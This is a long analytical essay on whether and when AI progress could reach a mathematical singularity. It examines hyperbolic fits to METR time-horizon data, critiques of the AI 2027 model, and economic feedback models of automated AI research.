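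AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the experiment. It argues that the doubling time depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. In the growth equation, titotal kept the growth rate g₀ fixed, while the response would keep the constant *a* fixed. If a 15-minute horizon doubles in 4.5 months, tracing the rule backwards gives a one-millisecond horizon a doubling time of three years and a wait of 30 years until the blowup.

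This answer is right if the rule is a law of AI progress, because a law has to hold at every level. But it does not explain why the cut should be 10%, and titotal's other objections concern the evidence for that figure. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data, which then had only 11 points, and the two fit almost equally well. One curve followed the same kind of rule, with a cut of 8.4%, and became infinite by 2030. The other also accelerated, but gave a time horizon of only a few months for 2030.

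Lifland and Jurkovic cited METR's finding that the doubling time was about 3.5 months in 2024 and early 2025, half the long-run figure. They also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. AI Futures Project now gives the recent speed-up little weight and relies mostly on versions of the second argument. Long tasks depend heavily on planning, splitting up the work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between long tasks, so a system that acquires them should improve on many at once.

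That is plausible, but it doesn't give a number. Lifland tried to estimate how much less time each doubling takes than the one before by comparing how hard various jumps in task length felt. Comparing a jump from one to four hours with one from one to four weeks implied 7% less. Comparing the one-to-four-week jump with one from one to four years implied 30% less. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 64 months away at 7% and 15 months away at 30%. Lifland does not treat these intuitions as strong evidence, and rejects 30% for the model partly because it fits the past badly.

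The critique also exposed a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing it delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After further corrections, some suggested by another reader and some by the authors, Lifland's median from this method had moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 had fallen from about 55% to 30%.

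The authors' next model, released in December 2025, keeps the shrinking doublings, with a median cut of 8%. Each doubling of the time horizon now requires 8% less growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) than the one before, rather than 8% less time. With the median cut, the time horizon becomes infinite after effective compute has grown by 12.5 times as many orders of magnitude as the first doubling requires. The calendar date therefore depends on how fast effective compute grows, which depends on how much AI speeds up research.

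Comparing measured time horizons with the graph in *AI 2027* is a popular test of the scenario's model, but it is less informative than it looks. titotal found that the simulations did not produce the graph's curve, and Lifland agreed that the curve did not represent the model. A reader in tdo's thread pointed out that the graph showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 managed 25 minutes in August. The plain 10% rule gives about 31 minutes for August 2025, close to the measured value.

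### What an infinite time horizon would mean

Unlike a population, a time horizon may be able to become infinite. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a future system succeeded more than half the time at tasks of every length, its time horizon would be infinite even though the system itself was limited. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) made this argument in METR's original paper on time horizons, which AI Futures Project quotes. They conclude that if AI ever matches human experts on all tasks, the trend in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential and rise without limit by the date such a system arrives.

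Titotal doubted that time horizons should go to infinity, since completing a task that takes a person a thousand years would be extraordinary for an AI. AI Futures Project replied that the measure is relative to people, so a system only has to do what people could do in that time, and a skilled coder running 100 times faster would probably qualify.

If this is right, a singularity in the time horizon could happen, unlike the others described so far. That possibility is still a poor reason to expect one on a particular date. The time horizon could grow exponentially until shortly before such a system appeared and then shoot up, in which case nobody could predict the jump from earlier data. METR also couldn't observe an infinite time horizon directly, because its longest tasks are finite.

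### A date from one series out of five

The most precise date comes from a more playful calculation in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026), which used five indicators to calculate a singularity on 18 July 2034, to the millisecond, and included a countdown clock. Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged", but describes the method clearly enough to show how such a date arises.

The indicators are scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test for language models), the amount of AI output that a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months. Pedersen fitted each with

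y = k/(t* − t) + c

where k and c are constants for that series. For each candidate date, Pedersen found the best k and c and noted how well the curve fitted. Four of the five series fitted better and better as the candidate date moved further away. A hyperbola with a very distant singularity is nearly a straight line, so these series gave no date at all, only the end of whatever range Pedersen searched. The count of papers was the exception, with a best fit at a finite date.

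The date therefore depended entirely on that one series. Without it, the date moved to the edge of the search range, while dropping any of the other four changed nothing. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. On its own, the list of five indicators made the date look much better supported than it was.

Pedersen points out that the count measures researchers' attention to surprising behaviour in AI, not the behaviour itself. It would rise if the word "emergent" became fashionable. Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people react to them at an accelerating one. The point about people is fair, but the data do not show that machines improve at a constant rate. Pedersen took the logarithm of output per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line means exponential growth. MMLU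 scores cannot rise above 100%, and the Copilot series has only two data points.

Even the evidence from the paper count is weaker than it seems, because Pedersen compared the hyperbola only with a straight line. Exponential growth also curves upwards, and the constant c lets the hyperbola approximate it. The two curves have the same curvature when the singularity date t* is about 2/g after the middle of the record, where g is the exponential growth rate. Fitting the hyperbola to a count that doubles every two years would therefore give a singularity date about six years after the middle of the record, even if the doubling continued forever.

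### Sornette's formula as a test

The essay *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* proposes fitting Sornette's LPPLS formula to the logarithm of the time horizon to make forecasts easier to refute. A forecaster would commit to a range for the critical time t_c, an exponent m between 0 and 1, and oscillations that speed up as t_c approaches. If the exponent or the oscillations turned out wrong, the hypothesis would fail before t_c arrived. AI companies might produce such oscillations by alternating between races to release models and pauses to raise money and train new ones.

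The essay includes no fit because METR's series is too short to estimate seven parameters. Its author will drop the hypothesis for this measure if a competent analyst attempts a fit within twelve months and finds an exponent outside the range or no significant oscillations.

A public commitment of this kind is welcome, but the formula is less suited to the job than the essay suggests. With m between 0 and 1, the time horizon would still be finite at t_c, as the price is at the end of a bubble, although the essay describes t_c as the date when the horizon stops being finite. The author would also have to define the expected "regime change" beforehand, which Sornette's group did not do for its sealed forecasts of bubbles. An exponential is also easier to refute than the essay suggests. For example, the one that gjm fitted in 2025 gives a value for every later date, which anyone can compare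 with METR's next measurement.

### The latest measurements

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest figures, from 20 November 2026. It reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

This is close to the 24 hours from gjm's exponential. The hyperbolas with powers of 1, 2 and 3 had all reached infinity by then, the last of them five days before the report. The *AI 2027* rule did better than the hyperbolas. Starting from a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, it gives about 50 hours for November 2026, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 22 hours. The measured figure is closer to 22 hours, but it is too uncertain to rule out either.

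Doubling times have nevertheless become shorter.

| Period | Doubling time (days) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 210 | Ziegler and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 | Greenblatt |
| January–August 2025 | 135 | Greenblatt |
| Reported in November 2026 | About 110 | Kinniment and colleagues |

The two middle figures come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Because doubling time is proportional to 1/g, it should fall to zero in a straight line if growth is hyperbolic. A line through the figures for 2024 and 2025 reaches zero in mid-2027. If the latest figure describes the middle of 2026, a line through it and the 2025 figure reaches zero in 2031. About a year of new data therefore moved the fitted singularity about four years later. The three estimates do not fall on one line, but they are too few and too rough to settle whether growth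 is hyperbolic.

### Hyperbola, faster exponential or different tasks?

A single step from one exponential to a faster one would also shorten the doubling times. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so works best in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check them. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. If a new training method caused the acceleration, the pace should settle at a higher level, or slow down again once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning faster than their total computing power grows.

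The timing fits a step fairly well. METR's January 2026 estimates already implied growth of about tenfold a year for recent models, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The latest report gives the same pace ten months later, whereas under the 10% rule the doubling time would have shrunk by about a month.

Hyperbolic growth requires feedback that keeps strengthening, and there is some evidence of feedback. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied research at Anthropic and found that progress there had become about twice as fast, probably mostly because AI now does part of the work. A single doubling could also be a one-time increase, and it is not yet clear whether another will follow.

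The third possibility is that the measuring scale changed. METR has revised its tasks twice since the original paper. After the first revision, METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, but the points fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale slightly less well. The recent pace was faster with the new tasks than with the old ones, so part of the drop from 135 to 110 days may reflect the revision.

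The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. A model can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could make progress appear to accelerate while models pass through that range. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect cannot explain the fast doublings since then. If anything, each of those doublings represents more progress than the ones just before them.

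Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

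A trend in checkable tasks may also be a poor guide to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the horizon observed in real work at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. The horizon observed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated one. A singularity date fitted to METR's figures would therefore not apply to ordinary research work, even if the fit were perfect.

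### What each explanation predicts for 2027

The table continues each pattern for a year from November 2026, starting with a time horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The first row shows the result if the recent speed-up was temporary or came from the choice of tasks, and growth returned to its long-run pace.

| Pattern | Time horizon in November 2027 | Doubling time by then | Singularity date |
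|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the long-run pace | 100 hours | 6.4 months | None |
| Faster exponential | 270 hours | 3.6 months | None |
| Hyperbola, each doubling 10% shorter | 390 hours | 2.4 months | November 2029 |
| Hyperbola, each doubling 20% shorter | 820 hours | 1.2 months | May 2028 |

After a year, the faster exponential and the milder hyperbola differ by a factor of only 1.4, well within the possible error in the time horizons, even though the hyperbola reaches a singularity two years later and the exponential never does. The doubling time is a better test because its errors are smaller. Over the year it would average 3.6 months for the exponential, 3.1 for the milder hyperbola and 2.4 for the steeper one. METR could probably recognise the steeper hyperbola by the end of 2027, but the milder one would be only just distinguishable from growth with no singularity.

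Even that assumes METR can measure time horizons of several hundred hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best model in March 2026 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the old suite, and METR had often guessed how long the longest tasks take people instead of timing them. The new suite includes longer tasks, but a 400-hour task would take a skilled person ten working weeks. If horizons grow as fast as either hyperbola implies, METR may run out of suitable tasks before it can tell which one is right.

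## What dates come out of models in which AI speeds up AI research?

Models of automated AI research put a singularity several months to several years after AI takes over that research. With somewhat less favourable but still plausible numbers, they produce no singularity. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses values that imply infinite progress after about 19 months. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a singularity within six years from a model that also covers research outside software.

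A curve fit estimates both the growth rate and the feedback exponent ε from the same series. In a feedback model, the researcher writes down how progress depends on research effort, estimates each part of that relationship separately, and then solves for the singularity date t*. The model can produce a date from a record of steady growth because the full feedback begins only when AI does the research. For the same reason, steady growth today is no evidence against the date, and nobody can test the central assumption directly until research has been automated.

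The model also does not give the date of full automation, when the wait for the singularity begins. Chan and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. If full automation came at the end of 2027, a wait of 19 months would end in July 2029. Any delay in automation would delay the singularity by the same amount.

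### From λ and β to a date

Chan and colleagues use Jones's equation with AI doing all the research, so ε = λ − β. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 for the returns to research effort and β = 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find. These give ε = 0.39, the value Li and colleagues use in their illustrations. Chan and colleagues also assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

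Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings, each shorter than the last, which take about 17 months in total. By then progress is roughly ten times as fast as at the start, so what would have taken a year at the starting rate takes about five weeks. In the equation, progress becomes infinite less than two months later, but they interpret this as the point where the model breaks down, not as a prediction.

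A singularity requires the ratio r = λ/β to be above 1, and here it is 1.386. The journalist 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from the history of three areas of AI research. Li and colleagues use a 90% credible interval of 0.727 to 2.094. If either r or its logarithm is normally distributed, that interval implies a chance of between 16% and 26% that r is below 1.

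Throughout the table, β is 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. When r is below 1, each later doubling takes longer than the one before.

| r | ε | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then | Months until the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | −0.28 | Never | – | None |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 31 | 89,000-fold | 34 |
| 1.386 | 0.39 | 17 | 370-fold | 19 |
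| 1.9 | 0.91 | 8.7 | 13-fold | 9.6 |
| 2.094 | 1.10 | 7.6 | 8-fold | 8.4 |

The fourth column matters because physical limits must eventually push r below 1, as Chan and colleagues accept. If that happened once software was 1,000 times better than at the start, the tenfold speed-up would still arrive with r = 1.386, but with r = 1.2 progress would be only about four times as fast when the limit was reached. A low r therefore delays the acceleration and makes it more likely that software reaches a limit before the tenfold speed-up.

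### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of software quality A is δ·L^λ·A^(−β), where L is research effort. If that growth rate has been steady, L^λ must have risen as fast as A^β, and so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of L)

For example, if better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every 9 months, and the number of researchers doubles every 12 months, r is 12/9, or 1.33.

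Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison using evidence on software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, with the number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1.

But r alone does not give a date. The time to the singularity depends on ε, which equals β·(r − 1), and only the ratio of λ to β can be inferred from a steady trend. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work would push λ below 1. With the same r, the same historical trend and the same first doubling, λ = 1 would put the singularity at 26 months instead of 19, and λ = 0.5 would put it at 49.

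A more serious problem is that AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and the supply of it has grown enormously. Suppose that software quality doubles three times while the number of researchers doubles twice and their computing power doubles six times. Counting only researchers gives r = 3/2, comfortably above the threshold. If computing power matters as much as people, effort has really doubled four times, and r is only 3/4. (These figures are invented, but the ambiguity is real.)

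The two explanations are hard to separate using past data because the number of researchers and the amount of computing power have grown together. An experiment could separate them, for instance by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power, or the same computing power but different numbers of AI assistants, and measuring how much each team achieves. Ho and Whitfill called for such evidence in an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Li and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues build on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r.

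### Inputs that AI cannot multiply

Even if r is above 1, the singularity can disappear when research needs something that does not grow with AI. This could be computing power, human judgement or time.

Suppose that doubling AI labour, with everything else fixed, multiplies total research effort by 2^s. If only AI labour matters, s is 1. If computers or people also contribute, s is smaller, and the exponent becomes ε = s·λ − β. A singularity then requires s to exceed 1/r. With r = 1.386, the threshold is 0.72, so fixed inputs with a weight of 28% or more would remove the singularity. With r = 2.094, at the top of the interval, they would need a weight of at least 52%.

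This calculation assumes that more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of something else. If research needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the limit is much stricter. For example, if people must still do 5% of the original work and nothing can speed that part up, research can never go more than 20 times as fast as before. At that limit, a year's progress would take just under three weeks, which is extremely fast but not a singularity.

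Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The required speed depends on the form of the bottleneck. In the fixed-proportions case, if the human share halved every year, the speed limit would double every year and growth would still be finite at every date. For a singularity, the human share would have to reach zero at some date, or keep falling faster as AI improved. The second possibility is coherent, since better AI should be able to take over more tasks, but it adds another feedback law that has to be measured.

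On computing power, Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed stock of chips would then support more and more experiments, so computing power would not be a fixed input. Forethought similarly answers the objection that training a new model takes months by arguing that training runs could become progressively shorter. Shorter runs would be enough for a very rapid acceleration, but a literal singularity would still require the training time to shrink towards zero.

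A company could also slow the loop by moving effort to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues show that diverting a fixed share only postpones the singularity. With λ = 1.40, permanently diverting half the effort would multiply the wait by 2.6, from 19 months to 50. The singularity would disappear only if the share of effort spent on making AI more capable kept falling, by about 18% at every doubling of software quality when r = 1.386.

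### Sectors that improve one another

Computing power can grow if people make better chips or more of them, so it need not be a fixed input. Tom Davidson had criticised Roodman's model for assuming a link between output and ideas that no longer worked. He later developed a model with three other economists in which AI can restore such links. In this model, research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

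An invented two-sector example shows how this can happen even when neither sector could accelerate alone. The table shows how each sector's growth rate changes when software or chips improve by 1%.

| Improvement | Software's growth rate | Chips' growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | Falls by 0.1% | Rises by 0.1% |
| 1% better chips | Rises by 0.5% | Falls by 0.3% |

Progress in software makes further progress in software harder because the easy ideas are found first, and the same is true of chips. But progress in each also speeds up the other. The combined system has a singularity if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two slowdowns. Here the product of the cross-effects is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the product of the slowdowns is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so there is a singularity. If 1% better software raised the growth rate of chips by only 0.05% instead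 of 0.1%, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.025 and there would be no singularity.

The date is extremely sensitive near this threshold. If software grows at 100% a year and the two sectors are accelerating in step, the singularity in the example is 40 years away. Raising the effect of software on chip research from 0.1% to 0.2% shortens that to 11 years.

This helps to explain the most striking number in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. They assume that AI fully automates software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. A small amount of automation elsewhere can matter a great deal, because it lets better software improve the other sectors, whose progress then feeds back into software. The result depends on

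- the growth rates at the start, which Davidson and colleagues calibrate to trends in AI progress;
- the two automation shares, 100% for software and 5% elsewhere;
- the strength of the links between sectors, and of diminishing returns within each one.

More automation or stronger links make the date earlier, and faster diminishing returns delay it or remove it. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, the wait would double. The six-year figure therefore comes from one scenario, which Davidson and colleagues call simple. It cannot be converted to a calendar date because software research is not yet fully automated.

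Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software figure is lower than the 74–84% chance of r above 1 that the credible interval implies. This seems reasonable, because an estimate of r does not include every bottleneck. Software has the lowest odds but could turn fastest, since it can change within days. New chip factories take years, so the acceleration that Forethought considers most likely would probably take the longest to develop.

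### A first look at the loop in operation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz reports that the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, that the interval around the estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That date is for reaching a certain level of ability, not for infinite progress, and it depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. AI's share of research work is still rising quickly, which would speed up research for a while even if r were below 1. Once AI does all the work, its share can't rise any further, and with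 computing power fixed, progress then speeds up only if r is above 1.

Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks the key question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate with computing power held fixed. METR's published findings are of limited help in calculating this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

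## Is a singularity date a forecast or a sign that the model breaks down?

A singularity date is at least a sign that the model breaks down for any quantity that cannot become infinite, because the quantity must leave the fitted curve before that date. The date can also be a reasonable forecast of when the quantity will reach very high levels, but only if the quantity follows the curve for most of the rise, which cannot be established from past data.

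### Three interpretations of the date

Some researchers treat t* as the date of a real and extreme event. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), for example, gives a time for the singularity but describes the event only qualitatively, with no indicator values. Such an event is hard to disprove, but the curve used to date it is easy to check. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1/(ε·(t* − t)), so with ε = 1 a quantity must be growing at 10% a year when the singularity is ten years away and at 20% when it is five years away. Growth well below the required rate counts against the date long before it arrives. For Roodman's median date of 2047, with ε = 0.55, world output would have to grow by about 9% in 2027. It grew by about 3.5% a year in the 2010s.

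Johansen and Sornette interpret t* as the approximate time of a regime change. They think singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition". One of their examples is a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, its rotation speeds up, and in the ideal equations it completes infinitely many rotations in a finite time. Air drag and contact with the table prevent this, but the coin still stops abruptly. The time at which its speed becomes infinite in the equations would be a useful forecast of when it stops.

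This interpretation fails if the change happens too far from t* for the date to have been a useful guide. Johansen and Sornette count the peak in population growth as the start of the transition, but it was 80 years away from their date, which had a margin of ten years. They consider the gap small compared with their 2,000-year record. That seems too generous, since the same gap would look even smaller in a record that began earlier. A forecast of a regime change must define the change and give a time window for it in advance.

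In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proposes treating t* as physicists often treat singularities in their models, as a sign of where the model must fail. Something missing from the equation has to change the growth before t*. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinite progress in their model of AI research the same way. This interpretation is the safest because it follows from the equation alone, but it is also the least informative, since the model could fail next year or the day before t*.

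A singularity date could be a literal forecast only if the measured quantity could actually become infinite, and a few measures allow this. Ord's example is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100%. Physicists call a singularity that comes from the choice of measure a coordinate singularity. The edge of a black hole looked like a real singularity for decades, until physicists found that different coordinates removed it.

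The date by which the model must break down also depends on the equation and its fitted constants, so it moves whenever new data change the estimates. Sornette's interpretation adds the claim that the breakdown will come near t*, and anyone who forecasts an extreme event also claims that the quantity will reach very high levels first. Both claims depend on how closely the real process can follow the curve.

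### Why high levels bunch together before the date

The best argument for taking a singularity date seriously does not need infinity at all. On a hyperbola, all very high levels lie close together in time, just before t*. Once the quantity has risen M-fold, the share of the original wait that remains is

M^(−ε)

A thousandfold rise leaves 0.1% of the wait if ε = 1 and about 7% if ε = 0.39.

| ε | Wait left after a tenfold rise | After a thousandfold rise | After a millionfold rise |
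|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.55 | 28% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| 0.39 | 41% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.15 | 71% | 35% | 13% |

If ε is 0.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away. A thousandfold rise comes after 17.7 months, and a millionfold rise less than three days before the singularity. A forecaster who does not know which level matters can use t* for both and be wrong by little more than a month. In Roodman's curve for world output, large increases also bunch together near the singularity. Output reaches $500 trillion in 2037, ten times its 2007 level, then $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion 11 months later.

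Ord defends hyperbolic models on related grounds. If the quantity can rise by many orders of magnitude before it meets a limit, a hyperbola that fits for only a short time may still cover a huge range of levels. If it predicted those levels better than an exponential did, it would be a successful model, even though it eventually failed.

The argument is weaker when feedback is weak. With ε = 0.15, roughly the value implied by the *AI 2027* rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, more than a third of the wait until t* remains after a thousandfold rise. The argument is also weaker for thresholds defined by growth rate. Because the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, a tenth of the wait remains when growth is ten times as fast as today, whatever ε is. The bunching of high thresholds near t* also does not make t* more certain. If the estimate of t* could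 be wrong by ten years, so could the date of every high threshold.

### Where a cutoff ends the curve

A real process may leave the curve before it gets anywhere near those levels. Suppose that no doubling can take less than some minimum time, d_min. Adding up that doubling and all the shorter ones that would have followed shows that the curve must end

d_min/(1 − 2^(−ε))

before t*. If the first doubling takes d₀, the number of doublings before that point is

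n = log₂(d₀/d_min)/ε

If ε = 0.39, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the doubling time cannot fall below one month, the quantity follows the hyperbola for n = 2.17/0.39, or about 5.6, doublings, which is a 47-fold rise. It leaves the hyperbola 14.8 months after the start, about 4.2 months before t*.

The table shows how much the time for a thousandfold rise depends on the floor, the shortest possible doubling time. Its last column assumes that growth continues at the floor after it leaves the hyperbola. Without a floor, the thousandfold rise would take 17.7 months.

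| Shortest possible doubling | Rise before leaving the curve | Months before t* | Months from start to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8-fold | 12.7 | 31.7 |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| 1 month | 47-fold | 4.2 | 19.2 |
| Half a month | 280-fold | 2.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 day | 300,000-fold | 0.1 | 17.7 |

Halving the floor on the doubling time allows about six times as large a rise before growth departs from the hyperbola. With a floor of three months, the departure comes almost at once, and t* is a poor guide to any high threshold. With a floor of one month, the departure is also early, but the thousandfold rise still comes within days of t* because fast exponential growth continues afterward. For ε = 0.39, this growth carries the quantity to about 19 times its departure level by t*, whatever the floor. For any threshold above that level, t* is too early. With the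 one-month floor, a millionfold rise takes 29 months, ten months longer than the wait for t*. If growth instead stops after the departure, the quantity never reaches the higher thresholds.

The floor has to come from knowledge of the process, because a good fit does not reveal it. In this example, the curves with floors of three months and one day are identical for the first 6.3 months, so perfect data from that period would fit both equally well and give the same t*. An obvious physical limit may be far too low. For population, a floor of nine months, the length of a pregnancy, would let a hyperbola with ε = 1 continue until 18 months before t*. The fastest actual doubling took 37 years, and a floor of that length would end the hyperbola 74 years before t*.

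For AI, the most useful evidence about the floor is probably the generation time. The doubling time also depends on how much each trip round the feedback loop adds:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(improvement factor per trip)

If a company trains a new model every six months and each is eight times as capable as the last, capability doubles every two months. A minimum generation time therefore sets a minimum doubling time only if the improvement per generation is also limited. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These figures would help locate the cutoff, whereas a longer record of capabilities might not do so until growth had already reached it.

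### What can follow a breakdown

Once growth stops following the hyperbola, it may level off, become exponential, peak and decline, or speed up further. The fit gives almost no information about which will happen.

A coming plateau can be hard to detect until very late. Ord models one by subtracting a damping term that is tiny at first and eventually cancels growth. Suppose ε = 1 and the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level. Damping then slows growth by only 0.01% when the quantity has risen tenfold and by 1% when it has risen a hundredfold, by which point 99% of the wait for the singularity is over. For AI, the ceiling might come from the available training data, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or something inherent in the system that started the process. Ord stresses that growth could stop well below the limits of intelligence.

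Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress would go through two phases of exponential growth before such a plateau, the first at the pace of human research and the second faster, once the generation time could fall no further. A hyperbola might fit the transition between the two phases well but predict poorly what came next. If world output follows the nearly exponential curve in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, it will be only about 12 times as large in 2100 as in 2000, decades after the fitted hyperbolas reach infinity.

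Yakovenko gives an example of the same hyperbolic growth ending in two different ways. From 1700 to 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population. After 2030, Yakovenko's population curve falls, while the carbon dioxide curve keeps rising ever more slowly towards a constant level. This difference could not have been predicted from the three centuries of shared growth. Yakovenko gave carbon dioxide a curve without a peak because the gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and describes the eventual levelling-off as an optimistic assumption.

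Growth can also outpace a fitted curve. In Yakovenko's analysis, population began to outpace the slower curve around 1700, more than 1,400 years before that curve's singularity date. Johansen and Sornette include renewed acceleration among their scenarios for the period after t*, in which people might settle other planets and begin another era of growth, with its own singularity centuries later. Their other scenarios include a severe recession and a smooth transition to an economy in balance with nature. Roodman interprets the singularity as a sign of instability, which could lead to either a boom or a collapse, so a government that had only the date would not know which to prepare for.

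Even if the model breaks down before the singularity date, progress could still be too fast to manage. Ord points out that if AI made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. That speedup would carry many of the dangers people associate with a singularity.

### From a date to a usable forecast

A forecaster can make a singular fit more useful by replacing the date with probabilities of reaching finite, measurable thresholds. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, do this for AI systems that automate research on AI software. In a summary of the paper, they give a probability of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. According to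 Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Ajeya Cotra earlier put the probability of AI making world output grow by 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Models with and without a singularity can both produce such probabilities, so their forecasts can be compared directly.

The forecast should include an explicit probability of no singularity, because omitting it can change the headline figure a great deal. In the illustration by Li and colleagues, the median wait of 17 months applies only if a singularity occurs, which has a 74% chance under their distribution for the returns to AI research. Including the 26% chance that it never occurs raises the median to about 27 months and gives a 63% probability of a singularity within five years. These figures still assume that no cutoff intervenes.

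When the shape of the curve is uncertain, forecasters should average probabilities across several possible shapes. Singularity dates can't be averaged if some of the curves have none. Averaging levels gives the most explosive curve too much influence, and the average becomes infinite once any curve has passed its singularity. For example, the four growth patterns compared earlier put METR's time horizon at 100, 270, 390 or 820 hours in November 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives these patterns probabilities of 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and expects the measured value to be within a factor of two of the curve about two-thirds of the time. The probability of a measured time horizon above 300 hours is then about 42%. These weights are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

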